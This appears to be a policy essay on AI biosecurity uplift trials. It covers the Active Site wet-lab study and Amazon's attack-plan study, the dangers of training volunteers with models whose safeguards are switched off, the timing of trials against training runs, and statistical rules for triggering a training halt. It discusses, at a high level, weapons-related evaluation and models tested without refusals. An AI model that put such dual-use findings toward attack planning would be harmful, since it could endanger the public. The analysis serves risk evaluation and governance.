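However, Active Site gave its participants much that an attacker would have to find: a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, a stock of materials and quick checks on whether their DNA was correct. Participants could work on one task without having completed all the others, and the organisers had simplified some tasks. They also did not have to hide from the police, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project without further expertise or resources.

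Some restrictions could raise or lower the measured uplift. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions or message anyone for help. This probably lowered success in both arms, but it may have hurt the internet arm more, because participants with a model could still ask it questions. Outside the trial, a novice without AI might find a helpful stranger online, although asking could attract attention.

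For a lone novice, Active Site's completion rates probably overstate the chance of carrying out a whole attack, because the trial left out so many difficult steps. That is less clear for a skilled group with plenty of time. It is harder to tell whether the trial overstates or understates uplift, because that depends on how much models help with the missing steps.

### Could several proxies together set a limit?

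Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the attack plans in their study, so the experts' scores are projections. They call this artificiality an "irreducible property" of such research and want the field to develop better proxies. It is irreducible for whole attacks, since no ethical study could include one. But researchers can replace experts' guesses with results for some individual steps, as a wet-lab trial with harmless materials does for part of the laboratory work.

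Combining proxies can give an upper limit on success. If everyone attempts all five steps, the share who complete the chain cannot exceed the share who complete its hardest step. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 13%. If every possible attack required this sequence, no more than about 13% of similar novices could complete an attack with the same models in the same time.

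A useful lower limit is much harder to obtain. If 80% of people succeed at each of five steps, the share who complete all five could be anywhere from 80%, if the same people fail every step, to zero, if a different fifth fails at each. If any step is untested, the lower limit is zero whatever the results on the others.

The upper limit also caps uplift in percentage points. If at most 13% of people can succeed with a model, the gain cannot exceed 13 points. The risk ratio has no such cap, because the success rate without the model could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a halt agreement defined its threshold as a risk ratio for real attacks, proxy tasks could not put an upper limit on that ratio.

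Even the 13% limit rests on assumptions that the trial cannot test. The proxy must be no harder than the real step, and attackers must be no more capable or persistent than the participants. Organisers can make both assumptions more plausible by recruiting skilled participants and giving them good equipment and plenty of time. If the participants still fail, the real step is probably at least as hard. But if they succeed, that is only weak evidence of danger. To show that a model is dangerous, organisers would need a trial in which participants succeed with fewer resources than an attacker would have.

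The limit also assumes that the tested steps cannot be bypassed. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on unstudied ones. Testing proxies for several pathways would help, but only for pathways the organisers had thought of, and a more capable model might find another.

These assumptions are matters of expert judgement. The expert who made that point to Paskov and colleagues also suggested asking specialists and decision-makers before the trial starts how good a proxy is, and thought that recording their expectations could help with interpreting the results. This would make it harder for a government to accept a proxy beforehand and then call it unrealistic once the result was unwelcome, though it would not supply data about the missing steps.

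## Does running a trial become more dangerous as models approach the threshold?

Organisers use harmless tasks so that nobody makes a weapon during a trial, but participants still learn. Someone who has grown cells and produced a harmless virus with a model's help is better prepared to work with a dangerous virus. A more helpful model brings more participants to that level of skill, so a trial is most hazardous when the model is near the threshold, which is also when governments most need the result.

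Trials become more dangerous as models approach the threshold. To find out how much a model can help, organisers switch off its safeguards and give volunteers time to practise with it. If the model adds little, these volunteers finish about as capable as those who had only the internet. But with a model near the threshold, some of them learn to do things they could not have done otherwise, and organisers cannot observe that ability without first creating it.

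The Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, had the same problem. A handful of young physicists at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory tried to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, to find out whether a country with limited resources could do it. After three years they had answered the question by producing a design for a "credible nuclear weapon", according to the National Security Archive (2025). The physicists had security clearances and US law classified their design, but volunteers in an uplift trial usually have no clearance, and what they learn is not secret.

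### Where the danger comes from

Participants keep some of the skills they learn, so a trial of a more capable model could leave more people able to do dangerous work. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core sequence. If a better model raised that to 50%, about 150 people in an AI arm of 300 would complete it, compared with about 20 in an internet arm of the same size. They would lose some of their ability without the model, but they would keep the manual skills and know that the work was within their reach. Organisers also have little control over participants who leave. Active Site let volunteers withdraw without penalty, as research ethics requires, and follow-up ended on the trial's last day.

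A trial's records may be more useful to an attacker than any participant would be. Gupta and colleagues collected 6,829 conversations with Amazon's model and about 350 attack plans that people had written with its help. Experts scored the plans, so anyone who stole the files would also learn which ones the experts thought most likely to work.

Participants and staff may also have access to a less restricted model than the public does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving testers versions that don't refuse requests and letting them train a model further on weapons-related material. This reveals more of what the model can do, but it can create a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to sell. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) compares the most ambitious work of this kind to gain-of-function research in virology.

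Active Site limited this danger by logging activity and allowing access only on its own devices during study hours. But it added new models as developers released them, the last one four days before the trial ended. A risk assessment made at the start could not have covered what those models could do.

Publishing an alarming result can spread the danger further, because attackers learn from it which model to use and what it helps with. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that such results could encourage investment in weapons programmes, and repeats a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

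*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that companies and countries may want to warn each other when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Withholding results keeps them from attackers but also makes it harder for a rival state to believe them.

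### An expected-harm example

Suppose an AI arm has 300 people, roughly the number needed to detect a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% base rate. Suppose also that one participant in a million would later attempt an attack, and that the records or the model have a 0.1% chance of leaking and reaching ten attackers. The attack and leak probabilities are invented.

On average, the trial then helps 0.0003 attackers from among its participants and 0.01 through a leak. Multiplying these numbers by the gain in an attacker's chance of success gives the expected number of extra successful attacks, shown here per million trials of this kind:

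| Gain in chance of success | Attacks by participants | Attacks after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.3 | 10 |
| 1 point | 3 | 100 |
| 10 points | 30 | 1,000 |
| 50 points | 150 | 5,000 |

The danger is 500 times greater in the bottom row than in the top one. If volunteers are no more likely than other people to attempt an attack, leaks account for nearly all of the danger, which suggests that secure storage matters more than who takes part. But someone planning an attack would have good reason to sign up for the training. If one participant in 10,000 were planning an attack, the participants would be a greater danger than a leak.

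The number of attacks that a trial prevents also rises with the gain. Suppose that without a trial, the developer would release the model and ten attackers would use it, and that the trial has a 10% chance of preventing the release. On average, the trial keeps the model from one attacker and helps about 0.01 attackers, so it prevents about 100 times as many attacks as it causes, whatever the gain. So although a trial is most dangerous near the threshold, that is not enough reason to avoid running it there. In this example, the trial does more good than harm as long as it is more likely to change the decision than to leak.

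### What clinical trials do about danger

Drug trials can also hurt people, and medical researchers have rules for this. They randomise patients only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Otherwise they would knowingly give some patients worse care. In large or risky trials, an independent monitoring board reviews the results as they arrive and can stop the trial if a treatment is causing harm.

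Active Site's trial arguably met the condition of equipoise, since experts did not know how much the models would help. But equipoise makes a trial fair only to its participants. In an uplift trial, participants may gain new skills, while the main risk falls on outsiders, who benefit only if governments or developers act on the result.

A monitoring board for an uplift trial would also have to watch for success in the AI arm. That is the first sign of danger, and the harm itself might come years later, whereas harm in a drug trial usually appears as illness among the patients. The published methods of Active Site's trial mention neither a monitoring board nor a rule for stopping early. So few people completed the harmless core tasks that there would have been little reason to stop, but a trial of a much stronger model would need both a board and a stopping rule.

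A trial of a very dangerous model could train fewer people than a trial of a less dangerous one if it stopped once the answer was clear, because larger effects can be detected with fewer participants. At a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling takes about 320 people in the AI arm, of whom about 21 would succeed because of the model. Detecting a rise to 50% takes only about 15, of whom six or seven would succeed because of it. Early stopping would do less to prevent harm from a leak, since an attacker may need only a few transcripts or one copy of the model.

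To stop a trial in time, organisers would have to enrol people in small groups, which takes longer. Active Site randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, so by the time anyone completed the longer tasks, the others had already practised for weeks.

Repeated checks can also cause false alarms. If the model has no effect and a board tests the results five times at the 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will look significant. Researchers can correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks, but the trial then runs longer when the danger is real.

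A trial that stops early also gives a less precise estimate. Suppose a board stops a trial after 5 of 10 people in the AI arm have succeeded and none of 10 in the internet arm. If the model made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur less than 2% of the time. But the true success rate with the model could be from about 19% to 81%. A developer would probably act on that result, while a government opposed to a halt could argue that ten people per arm are too few to prove much.

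### What other precautions cost

Organisers can screen participants, as OpenAI did by checking criminal records. Active Site's published entry criteria cover age, English, availability and laboratory experience, but do not include a background check.

Screening can make participants even less like the attackers they represent. Paskov and colleagues note that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers already differ from them in motives, incentives and constraints. An organiser might want people who are obsessive, secretive and practised at getting past a model's refusals, but a security officer might reject them for those same traits. The Los Alamos pilot used the laboratory's own employees, who are easier to vet but unlike the general public.

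This loss of realism may be acceptable, because an uplift trial measures ability, not intent. Honest volunteers can stand in for attackers if they are as able and work as hard. Pay can encourage effort; Active Site, for example, paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. However, vetting will not catch everyone. The researcher the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters already worked in US Army biodefence.

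Screening for talented participants, who gain the most, makes a trial more dangerous because they could also do more harm with what they learn. METR expects that studies of whether AI helps expert teams design novel weapons will need more responsible oversight.

Organisers can also make the tasks less useful to an attacker. Hong and colleagues deliberately kept their tasks chemically and biologically disconnected, so their trial showed less about a complete project. Participants would learn less from easier tasks, but those tasks would also leave less room for a large gain to appear.

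Smaller groups produce fewer trained people and transcripts, but they also greatly reduce the trial's statistical power. If each arm had 80 people instead of 320, the power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to about 29%.

Another precaution is to test only models that are still well below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers, in which developers act on test results that suggest a model is approaching a dangerous capability but has not reached it. A trial at that stage is safer, but the parties must extrapolate from it to a stronger model, and they may disagree about how. The Nth Country Experiment led to a similar disagreement. The physicists designed a bomb but did not build it, and according to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers questioned the design and their own calculations disagreed with the physicists'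 results.

### Is it more dangerous not to know?

Supporters of uplift trials can reply that harmless proxies keep the added danger small. Universities already teach many students to grow cells and assemble DNA, so a few hundred more people with basic skills make little difference. The models in Active Site's trial were also commercial products, so an attacker could already get much of the same help without joining a trial, although the public versions had more safeguards.

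Not running a trial is also risky, because a government that does not know how much a model helps may let a dangerous one spread or restrict one that adds little. METR reports that Active Site's result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Amazon's study led the company to strengthen its model's safeguards before broader release. A few hundred people used the less protected version during the study, but far more might have used it if the study had not been run.

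This reply is convincing for models like those of 2025, but it becomes much weaker once a model can help most novices complete a harmless version of the whole laboratory process. Few courses could bring most beginners that far in eight weeks, so ordinary biology teaching would no longer be a fair comparison. Participants would still need dangerous materials and a way to use what they made, but the trial would have removed much of the technical barrier. Active Site's participants were far from this level.

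The reply is also weaker if the public cannot use the model. When a developer has withheld a model because of what it can do, a trial may be the main way outsiders gain access to it. If the model could help experts design something worse than existing weapons, a single participant or leaked transcript might cause a catastrophe.

A large trial would probably also add less at that level of capability. If small groups of vetted people kept completing the harmless process with the model and failing without it, recruiting hundreds more would make the estimate more precise but would probably not change the decision. The chance of a leak could then exceed the chance that the trial prevents any harm. Organisers would have good reason to refuse to run it, and the parties would have to base their decision on the smaller trials.

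## Can trial results arrive in time to stop a training run?

Trial results probably can't arrive in time to stop a training run if the organisers start from nothing. Active Site's participants began work on 26 June 2025, and the paper reporting their results is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. A permanent team with everything ready could probably report within about three months. Even then, the team would have tested an older model than the one developers were training, so a halt agreement would have to allow for the difference between the two.

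### Where the time goes

A laboratory trial involves design and pilot runs, ethics approval, recruitment, training for participants, laboratory work, analysis and review. Active Site's team of four spent more than a year and $1.9 million on these steps, according to METR. The laboratory work took only eight weeks.

Organisers can do much of the remaining work before the model exists. They can test the tasks, obtain approval, register the analysis plan and keep a list of willing volunteers. A team that reuses its tasks also avoids some early mistakes. On the second day of Active Site's trial, for example, the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on because so few people had passed the preliminary liquid-handling test.

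The laboratory work, analysis and review can't start until the model is available. Analysis and review took Active Site another 180 days, probably longer than a halt decision would need. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they knew which participants were in which arm, so they could have calculated the primary result soon after the last samples were assessed. Reading the transcripts for bad advice, running further analyses and judging whether publication was safe all take longer, but a decision could be made before most of that work is finished. If checking the primary result takes a month, the whole process takes about three months from the day participants first use the model.

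Money is a smaller problem than time. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial of 640 people would cost just under $8 million, and probably less because most of the costs are fixed. METR compares the $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. It adds that models tend to beat experts on a new benchmark within months, after which the benchmark can no longer help rule out a risk.

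### How far the models moved

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. Equal gaps on it are meant to represent equal differences in ability.

When Active Site's trial began, the best model named in its protocol was OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.1 on the index. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, in time for the last 12 of their 39 sessions. They got Claude Opus 4.1 almost two weeks after its release, for only the last five sessions. By the time the paper appeared, five models in turn had set a new record since the trial started, and the leading model was GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, about nine points above o3 and six above GPT-5. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so those gaps represent roughly eight and five months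 of progress.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A model that leads at the start of an eight-week trial will therefore usually have lost the lead by the end.

There has been no later wet-lab trial of comparable size, so the evidence has become more outdated as models have improved. Epoch AI's capability trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches about 169 by early December, 19 points above GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial.

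The index is only a rough guide to biological risk. It measures general ability, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also re-estimates scores as new results come in. At the index's launch, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Nobody has established a similar conversion for what a novice can do in a laboratory.

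Adding new models during a trial keeps it more up to date but makes the result harder to interpret. Active Site gave each new model to the whole AI arm at once, so the comparison with the internet arm remained fair, but the result describes a changing collection of models rather than any one of them. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study, because companies often change a model without telling its users. One expert they interviewed had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests while his team was designing an experiment. A halt agreement would probably need a fixed version, even though the result would be older, because the parties would have to know which model had passed the threshold.

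### Why lateness matters more for a halt

Even a release decision can rarely wait for a trial. According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR proposes letting some releases go ahead and correcting them later. If a trial shows that a model gives too much dangerous help, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. Later correction does not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

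A halt is meant to stop the next model, so every month spent waiting for a trial result gives the developer more time to train it. Suppose a three-month trial starts on the day a model is released. If the developer starts training a successor that week, the successor will be about three months into training when the result arrives. If the trial takes eight months, the successor may be finished and the model after it already in training.

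A late result still has some use, because a developer can stop a run partway through, or lock away or delete a finished model. But once the model exists, someone can steal it, and the developer has a strong reason to use it internally. The developer will also have spent most of the money, which makes stopping harder to accept. An agreement meant to prevent developers from building dangerous models would then depend on keeping those models locked up.

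Users also gain skill after a trial ends. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users can exploit AI now with how well they will exploit the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current ability, but the decision to halt training usually depends on what users will be able to do later. Uplift from a model can therefore pass the threshold even if the model isn't trained further.

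### Could trials run all the time?

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running independent trials about twice a year, and more often later. For periods that require constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as developers release new models.

With a regular schedule, the maximum age of the evidence is the time between trials plus the time each trial takes to produce results. If results come eight months after a trial starts and a new trial starts every six months, the latest result will describe models that are between eight and 14 months old. Getting results in three months would reduce that to between three and nine months. Faster reporting would therefore lower the maximum age nearly as much as running trials almost continuously with an eight-month wait for results.

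A continuous trial would give more current results, but fewer participants would use each model. Detecting a doubling of Active Site's base rate takes about 640 people. At Active Site's rate of 153 people every eight weeks, the laboratory work would take about 34 weeks, during which the leading model would typically change nearly five times. Organisers could combine results across models to estimate whether uplift is rising, but they would learn little about any single model.

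METR says that adding another model for existing participants is straightforward. This avoids recruiting more people, but if participants can use several models, nobody can tell which one made the difference. Comparing models properly requires an extra group for each. The internet arm also needs new members each time a model is added, because online resources and people's skills change.

### Testing a model before it is finished

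Organisers could start earlier by testing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. For a 20-week training run, a three-month trial of a checkpoint saved in the seventh week would produce results just as the run ended. To leave time to stop the run, organisers would need an even earlier checkpoint, from which they would learn less about the final model. Developers often teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems late in training, so an early checkpoint may be a much worse assistant than the finished model.

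The developer could instead pause at the checkpoint and wait for the result. This would solve the timing problem, but every large run would stop for three months, including the runs that turned out to be safe. Companies might accept that for an occasional very large increase in capability, but they are unlikely to accept it for every model.

Outside evaluators can already test models before release. Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to external evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, before releasing them in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Amazon's trial of written attack plans also used an unreleased model, and participants needed at most two days. Paper exercises like that could fit inside a training run, but their results would have the weaknesses of written plans as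 evidence about laboratory work.

### Can benchmarks fill the gaps between trials?

METR's proposal relies on benchmarks between the twice-yearly trials. Developers would run the benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how much real help a given score represents.

Benchmarks have already failed to predict laboratory results, but this does not by itself rule out calibrating them against trials. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on such tests, but found no significant difference on its primary endpoint. If a trial shows that a very high score went with little uplift, another model with the same score and similar training will probably provide little uplift too.

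A halt requires predicting uplift at higher scores, which is difficult. Suppose organisers repeat Active Site's trial with a model that scores ten index points higher, then draw a straight line through the two results to predict uplift from a third model another ten points ahead. The 95% margin of error on Active Site's difference in success rates is about 7.5 percentage points. If the second trial is equally precise, the margin on the prediction is about 17 percentage points. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find, and the prediction could not reliably distinguish an uplift of that size from none. With 320 people per arm in both trials, the margin would still be about eight percentage points.

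Those figures also assume that uplift rises in a straight line, which nobody has shown. It could stay near zero until models stop making one crucial mistake and then rise quickly. The biology benchmarks might not register the change, because a test is bad at distinguishing between models that score close to 100%, as Epoch AI notes. A benchmark also wouldn't detect that users had become better at asking questions.

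Tests based on earlier trials seem more promising than exam questions. RAND and SecureBio have used records from Active Site's trial to check whether newer models avoid the mistakes that misled participants. Developers could put the novices' original questions to every new model within days. This would test the model on the confused and incomplete questions that beginners ask, but it would not show how the rest of the exchange would go, because a better answer would have led the novice to do something different. Such tests could show that a new trial is urgent, but by themselves they would be weak grounds for either halting or continuing a training run.

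### How large would a safety margin have to be?

If evidence always arrives late, the parties can agree to halt when a tested model is still a set margin below the threshold. The margin has to cover the progress developers can make before the next result arrives, so it equals the growth rate multiplied by the greatest age the latest evidence can reach.

Take Epoch AI's growth rate of 14 points a year. Suppose the parties want to prevent any model from raising novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and that uplift doubles with every ten points on the index. The doubling rate is invented, since nobody has measured it. The table shows the uplift at which they would have to halt, and the number of people per arm needed to detect it from Active Site's 6.6% base rate with 80% power:

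| Trial schedule | Greatest age of evidence | Margin on the index | Uplift that requires a halt | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months, results after eight | 14 months | 16 points | 4.8 percentage points | 550 |
| Every six months, results after three | 9 months | 10.5 points | 7.2 percentage points | 270 |
| Every two months, results after three | 5 months | 6 points | 10 percentage points | 160 |
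| Instant results | None | None | 15 percentage points | 80 |

Slow trials need a wide margin, so they must detect a smaller effect, which takes more people. In Active Site's laboratory space, a trial with the 1,100 people in the top row would take more than a year, making the evidence older still and the margin wider. Finishing in eight weeks would require about seven times as much space. The schedule with a trial every two months would require only about twice as much, so paying for faster trials could also make each one smaller.

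These margins are too small if developers have unreleased models that are ahead of the ones being tested. A three-month lead would add 3.5 points to the margin needed. Progress is also uneven. The top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for early December 2026 is about six points above the trend, so parties that wanted only a 5% chance of being overtaken by an unusually good model would have to add roughly six more points.

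The growth rate can change. Epoch AI finds that models without explicit reasoning training improved by only six points a year. A government that used this rate in mid-2024 to cover 14 months of progress would have chosen a margin of seven points. The first reasoning models arrived that September, and the frontier then rose at more than twice the assumed rate. A fixed margin would have been too small, so the parties would need to revise it as new measurements came in.

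The parties also need time to act on a result. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building them can take months. A halt needs similar preparation, including legal powers and a way to check that training has stopped. If governments began preparing only after seeing the result and took six months, developers would gain another seven points.

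## What rule should turn a trial result into a decision to halt?

Active Site's result could justify either a halt or continued training, depending on the rule. The risk ratio for the core laboratory tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Training would continue under a rule that requires proof that the model is dangerous before a halt, but would stop under a rule that requires proof that the model does not double people's success. The trial result can't determine which rule is right, so the parties have to agree on one before they see it.

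### Four rules and one result

The simplest rule is to halt if uplift is statistically significant. Active Site's trial had a one-sided p-value of 0.759, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so training would continue under this rule. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the halt, and a small trial will rarely meet it. A very large trial, however, could trigger a halt over a gain that hardly anyone would call dangerous. With 100,000 people in each arm, a rise in success from 6.6% to 7% would usually be significant.

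The rule can avoid halts over trivial gains by also requiring a large effect, such as a risk ratio of at least 2. Active Site's result fails both parts of this rule, so training again continues. The parties still have to specify whether the best estimate or the lower end of the 95% interval must reach 2. A model whose true ratio is exactly 2 will meet the condition only about half the time if they use the best estimate, however large the trial, and almost never if they use the lower end.

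A third rule reverses the burden of proof by halting training unless the trial excludes uplift above an agreed margin, as in an equivalence test. Active Site's interval has an upper limit of 2.62, so the same result would halt training if the margin were twofold and let it continue if the margin were threefold.

This rule is very hard for a small trial to satisfy. With 77 people per arm and a base rate of 6.6%, a trial of a model that makes no difference would fail to exclude a doubling about four times in five, and a tripling more than half the time. Governments that adopted the rule and paid only for trials of this size would halt training over most harmless models.

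The fourth rule is to halt if the expected loss from continuing is greater than the expected loss from halting. It depends on how bad each mistake would be:

| Rule | Decision on Active Site's result |
|---|---|
| Halt if uplift is significant | Continue |
| Halt if uplift is significant and at least twofold | Continue |
| Halt unless the trial excludes a doubling | Halt |
| Halt unless the trial excludes a tripling | Continue |
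| Halt if continuing has the higher expected loss | Halt if a miss costs more than about 13 times as much as a false alarm |

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let $p$ be the probability that uplift is above the threshold. $C_{halt}$ is the loss from a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ is the loss from a miss, each compared with the correct decision. Halting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)\,C_{halt}$. Continuing is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected loss is $p\,C_{miss}$. The second is larger when:

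$$p > \frac{C_{halt}}{C_{halt} + C_{miss}}$$

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless halt. If the two are equally bad, the parties should halt when $p$ is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

The probability $p$ has to come from a Bayesian analysis, so it depends on the prior. Here are three analysts' results from the same nine successes in Active Site's trial, with a doubling as the threshold:

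| View before the trial | Probability that the true ratio is above 2 | Halt if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| No view about either arm's success rate | 7% | 13 false alarms |
| 95% sure that the ratio lay between a half and two | 0.7% | 140 false alarms |
| 95% sure that the ratio lay between one and five | 27% | 3 false alarms |

The third view is roughly what someone might have believed after reading the specialists' forecasts, which implied a ratio of 2.25. Hong and colleagues' pooled model of all five tasks also gives about 7% for the core sequence, judging by its published interval.

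Governments will find it even harder to agree on how bad each error is than on the prior. A country whose companies lead in AI loses more from a halt than a country that is behind, and the country that is behind might even gain. Suppose one government thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 100 times as bad. Their cut-offs are about 9% and 1%, so even if both accept the 7% figure, the first will want to continue and the second to halt.

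In principle the expected-loss rule is the best of the four, because only it accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But it would work badly as the text of an agreement, since each party could change its estimate of that harm once it knew the result. Negotiators could instead use the formula to bargain over a margin and acceptable error rates, then write those numbers into a version of the third rule. They would still need to pay for trials large enough to clear a harmless model.

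### Amazon's criteria

Amazon's Threshold Exceedance Criteria are the most detailed published rule for judging an uplift trial. Gupta and colleagues applied them to plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The first criteria set who can take part and require the scenarios to cover several stages of an attack that aims to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario instead covered acquiring and smuggling material.

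Four further criteria, C0 to C3, concern the model:

| Criterion | What the study must find | Domains that met it |
|---|---|---|
| C0, material uplift | Scores rise significantly, and by at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones | Radiological |
| C1, expert-level instruction | Experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert level | All four |
| C2, technical instruction | More than 70% of plans made with the model involved at least one conversation with practical technical instructions | All four |
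| C3, reliability | Experts' estimates of success reach the rate of past real-world attempts | Radiological |

C0 is the main criterion, but Gupta and colleagues would conclude that a model provides uplift only if a study meets all four criteria. The model passed C1 and C2 in every domain, so those two did little to distinguish the domains.

Experts scored each stage of a plan on several measures, such as technical accuracy, completeness and the chance of avoiding the police. C0 required at least one measure to pass in both of the study's comparisons, one for plans written from scratch and one for revised plans. To pass, a measure had to show a difference that was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and at least a tenth of the measure's range, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

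This form of the second rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims uplift. It is also harder to meet than it looks. If the true effect on a measure is exactly a tenth of the range, the observed difference will reach that size about half the time in each comparison. It would reach it in both only about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't quite, because they share some first-day plans. The rule is easier to meet because any one measure can qualify, but a model at the limit on a single measure would still probably pass as safe.

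It is unclear how the radiological result satisfied C0, which requires significant gains in both new and revised plans. The summary table marks the domain as having met the criterion, but the written results mention a significant gain only for new plans, and the recommendations that follow are also about help with new plans. There may have been a large enough gain on the same measure in the revised plans, but none is mentioned in the text. This matters little for Amazon's internal review, because the company strengthened the safeguards anyway. Under a halt agreement, a losing party would probably challenge this point first.

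C3 has a different weakness, which is that a score too low to pass for one type of weapon can pass for another. Gupta and colleagues took its thresholds from databases of past plots and thefts. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214 led to the use of one, so chemical plans needed an estimated 55% chance of delivering the weapon to pass. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so radiological plans needed just 7%. The radiological plans scored 23% and passed. The chemical plans scored 11% and failed, although 11% would have passed under the radiological threshold.

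This makes some sense, since a moderate chance of success is more of a change in a field where nearly everyone has failed. But C3 is based only on plans made with the model. People without it might have reached the same level, so C3 measures how promising the plans are, not how much the model improved them. Some thresholds also rest on very few cases. No biological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the 100-casualty threshold on four plots that caused at least ten.

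### Errors add up over a series of trials

An agreement would apply its rule repeatedly. METR suggests trials about twice a year, which would mean ten in five years. If none of the models provides any uplift and each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

A stricter test would prevent most of these false alarms. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, partly because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that level, the chance of a false alarm over ten trials falls to about 5%. But, like a Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes, this would cut 80% power to about 50%, so trials would miss real effects much more often. Kelly and colleagues set this standard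 for research claims, where waiting for more evidence usually does little harm, but waiting could do more if a dangerous model is in training. They also prefer to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong rather than as significant or not, and a halt agreement could use those grades only if it attached a different action to each.

Repeating a weak trial is not a reliable cure for misses either. If each trial has 36% power, as Active Site's did for a doubling of the odds, three in a row will all miss the effect $0.64^3$, or 26%, of the time. The parties could combine three such trials in different ways:

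| Rule for three trials | Chance of a false alarm if there is no uplift | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if any one is significant | 14% | 74% |
| Halt if at least two are significant | 0.7% | 30% |
| Halt if the combined data are significant | 5% | 72% |

Combining the data is the best of these options, with nearly the same power as the first and about a third as many false alarms. It requires the trials to use the same tasks and similar participants, and it assumes that uplift stays the same between trials. If models are improving, the combined figure will understate the uplift from the newest one.

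Under the third rule, the risk of at least one needless halt grows with each trial. Even if each trial is large enough to clear a harmless model 90% of the time, the chance of clearing ten such models in a row is only 35%. An agreement with this rule would need a quick way to repeat a trial when a model fails, or it would soon lose the support of companies that had done nothing dangerous.

### Deciding as the results come in

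Organisers can also use a sequential design, in which they repeat the test during the trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. They can correct for the extra checks in several ways. With five checks, one common plan requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. Another starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 at the last check. The second plan rarely stops a trial early, but it loses very little power if the trial runs to the end.

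In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that lets researchers check the evidence after every result. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the data, for example that the model makes no difference and that it doubles the success rate. Suppose the arms are the same size and success is rare. Each success is then equally likely to come from either arm if the model makes no difference, but has a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI arm if the model doubles the success rate.

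The evidence score starts at 1. Each success in the AI arm multiplies it by 4/3, the ratio of two-thirds to one-half, and each success in the internet arm multiplies it by 2/3. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, the organisers stop the trial and report a doubling if the score reaches 16, or no doubling if it falls to about 0.21.

Active Site's trial had four successes in the AI arm and five in the internet arm. That gives a score of 0.42, meaning the results are about 2.4 times as likely if the model makes no difference as if it doubles success. This is some evidence against a doubling, but not enough to end the trial, so the organisers would keep recruiting.

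At Active Site's base rate, a sequential trial of this kind would need about 350 people on average, whether the model doubled success or made no difference. A fixed trial with the same error rates would need about 500. The earlier figure of 640 is for a two-sided test, which can also detect whether the model lowers success. The sequential trial would need the most people, about 470 on average, if the true ratio of success rates were about 1.4, roughly midway between the two hypotheses.

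In practice the saving would be smaller, because organisers would have to recruit in groups and check the results after each one. They would also need to set a maximum size for the trial, because an unlucky one could go on far longer than the average.

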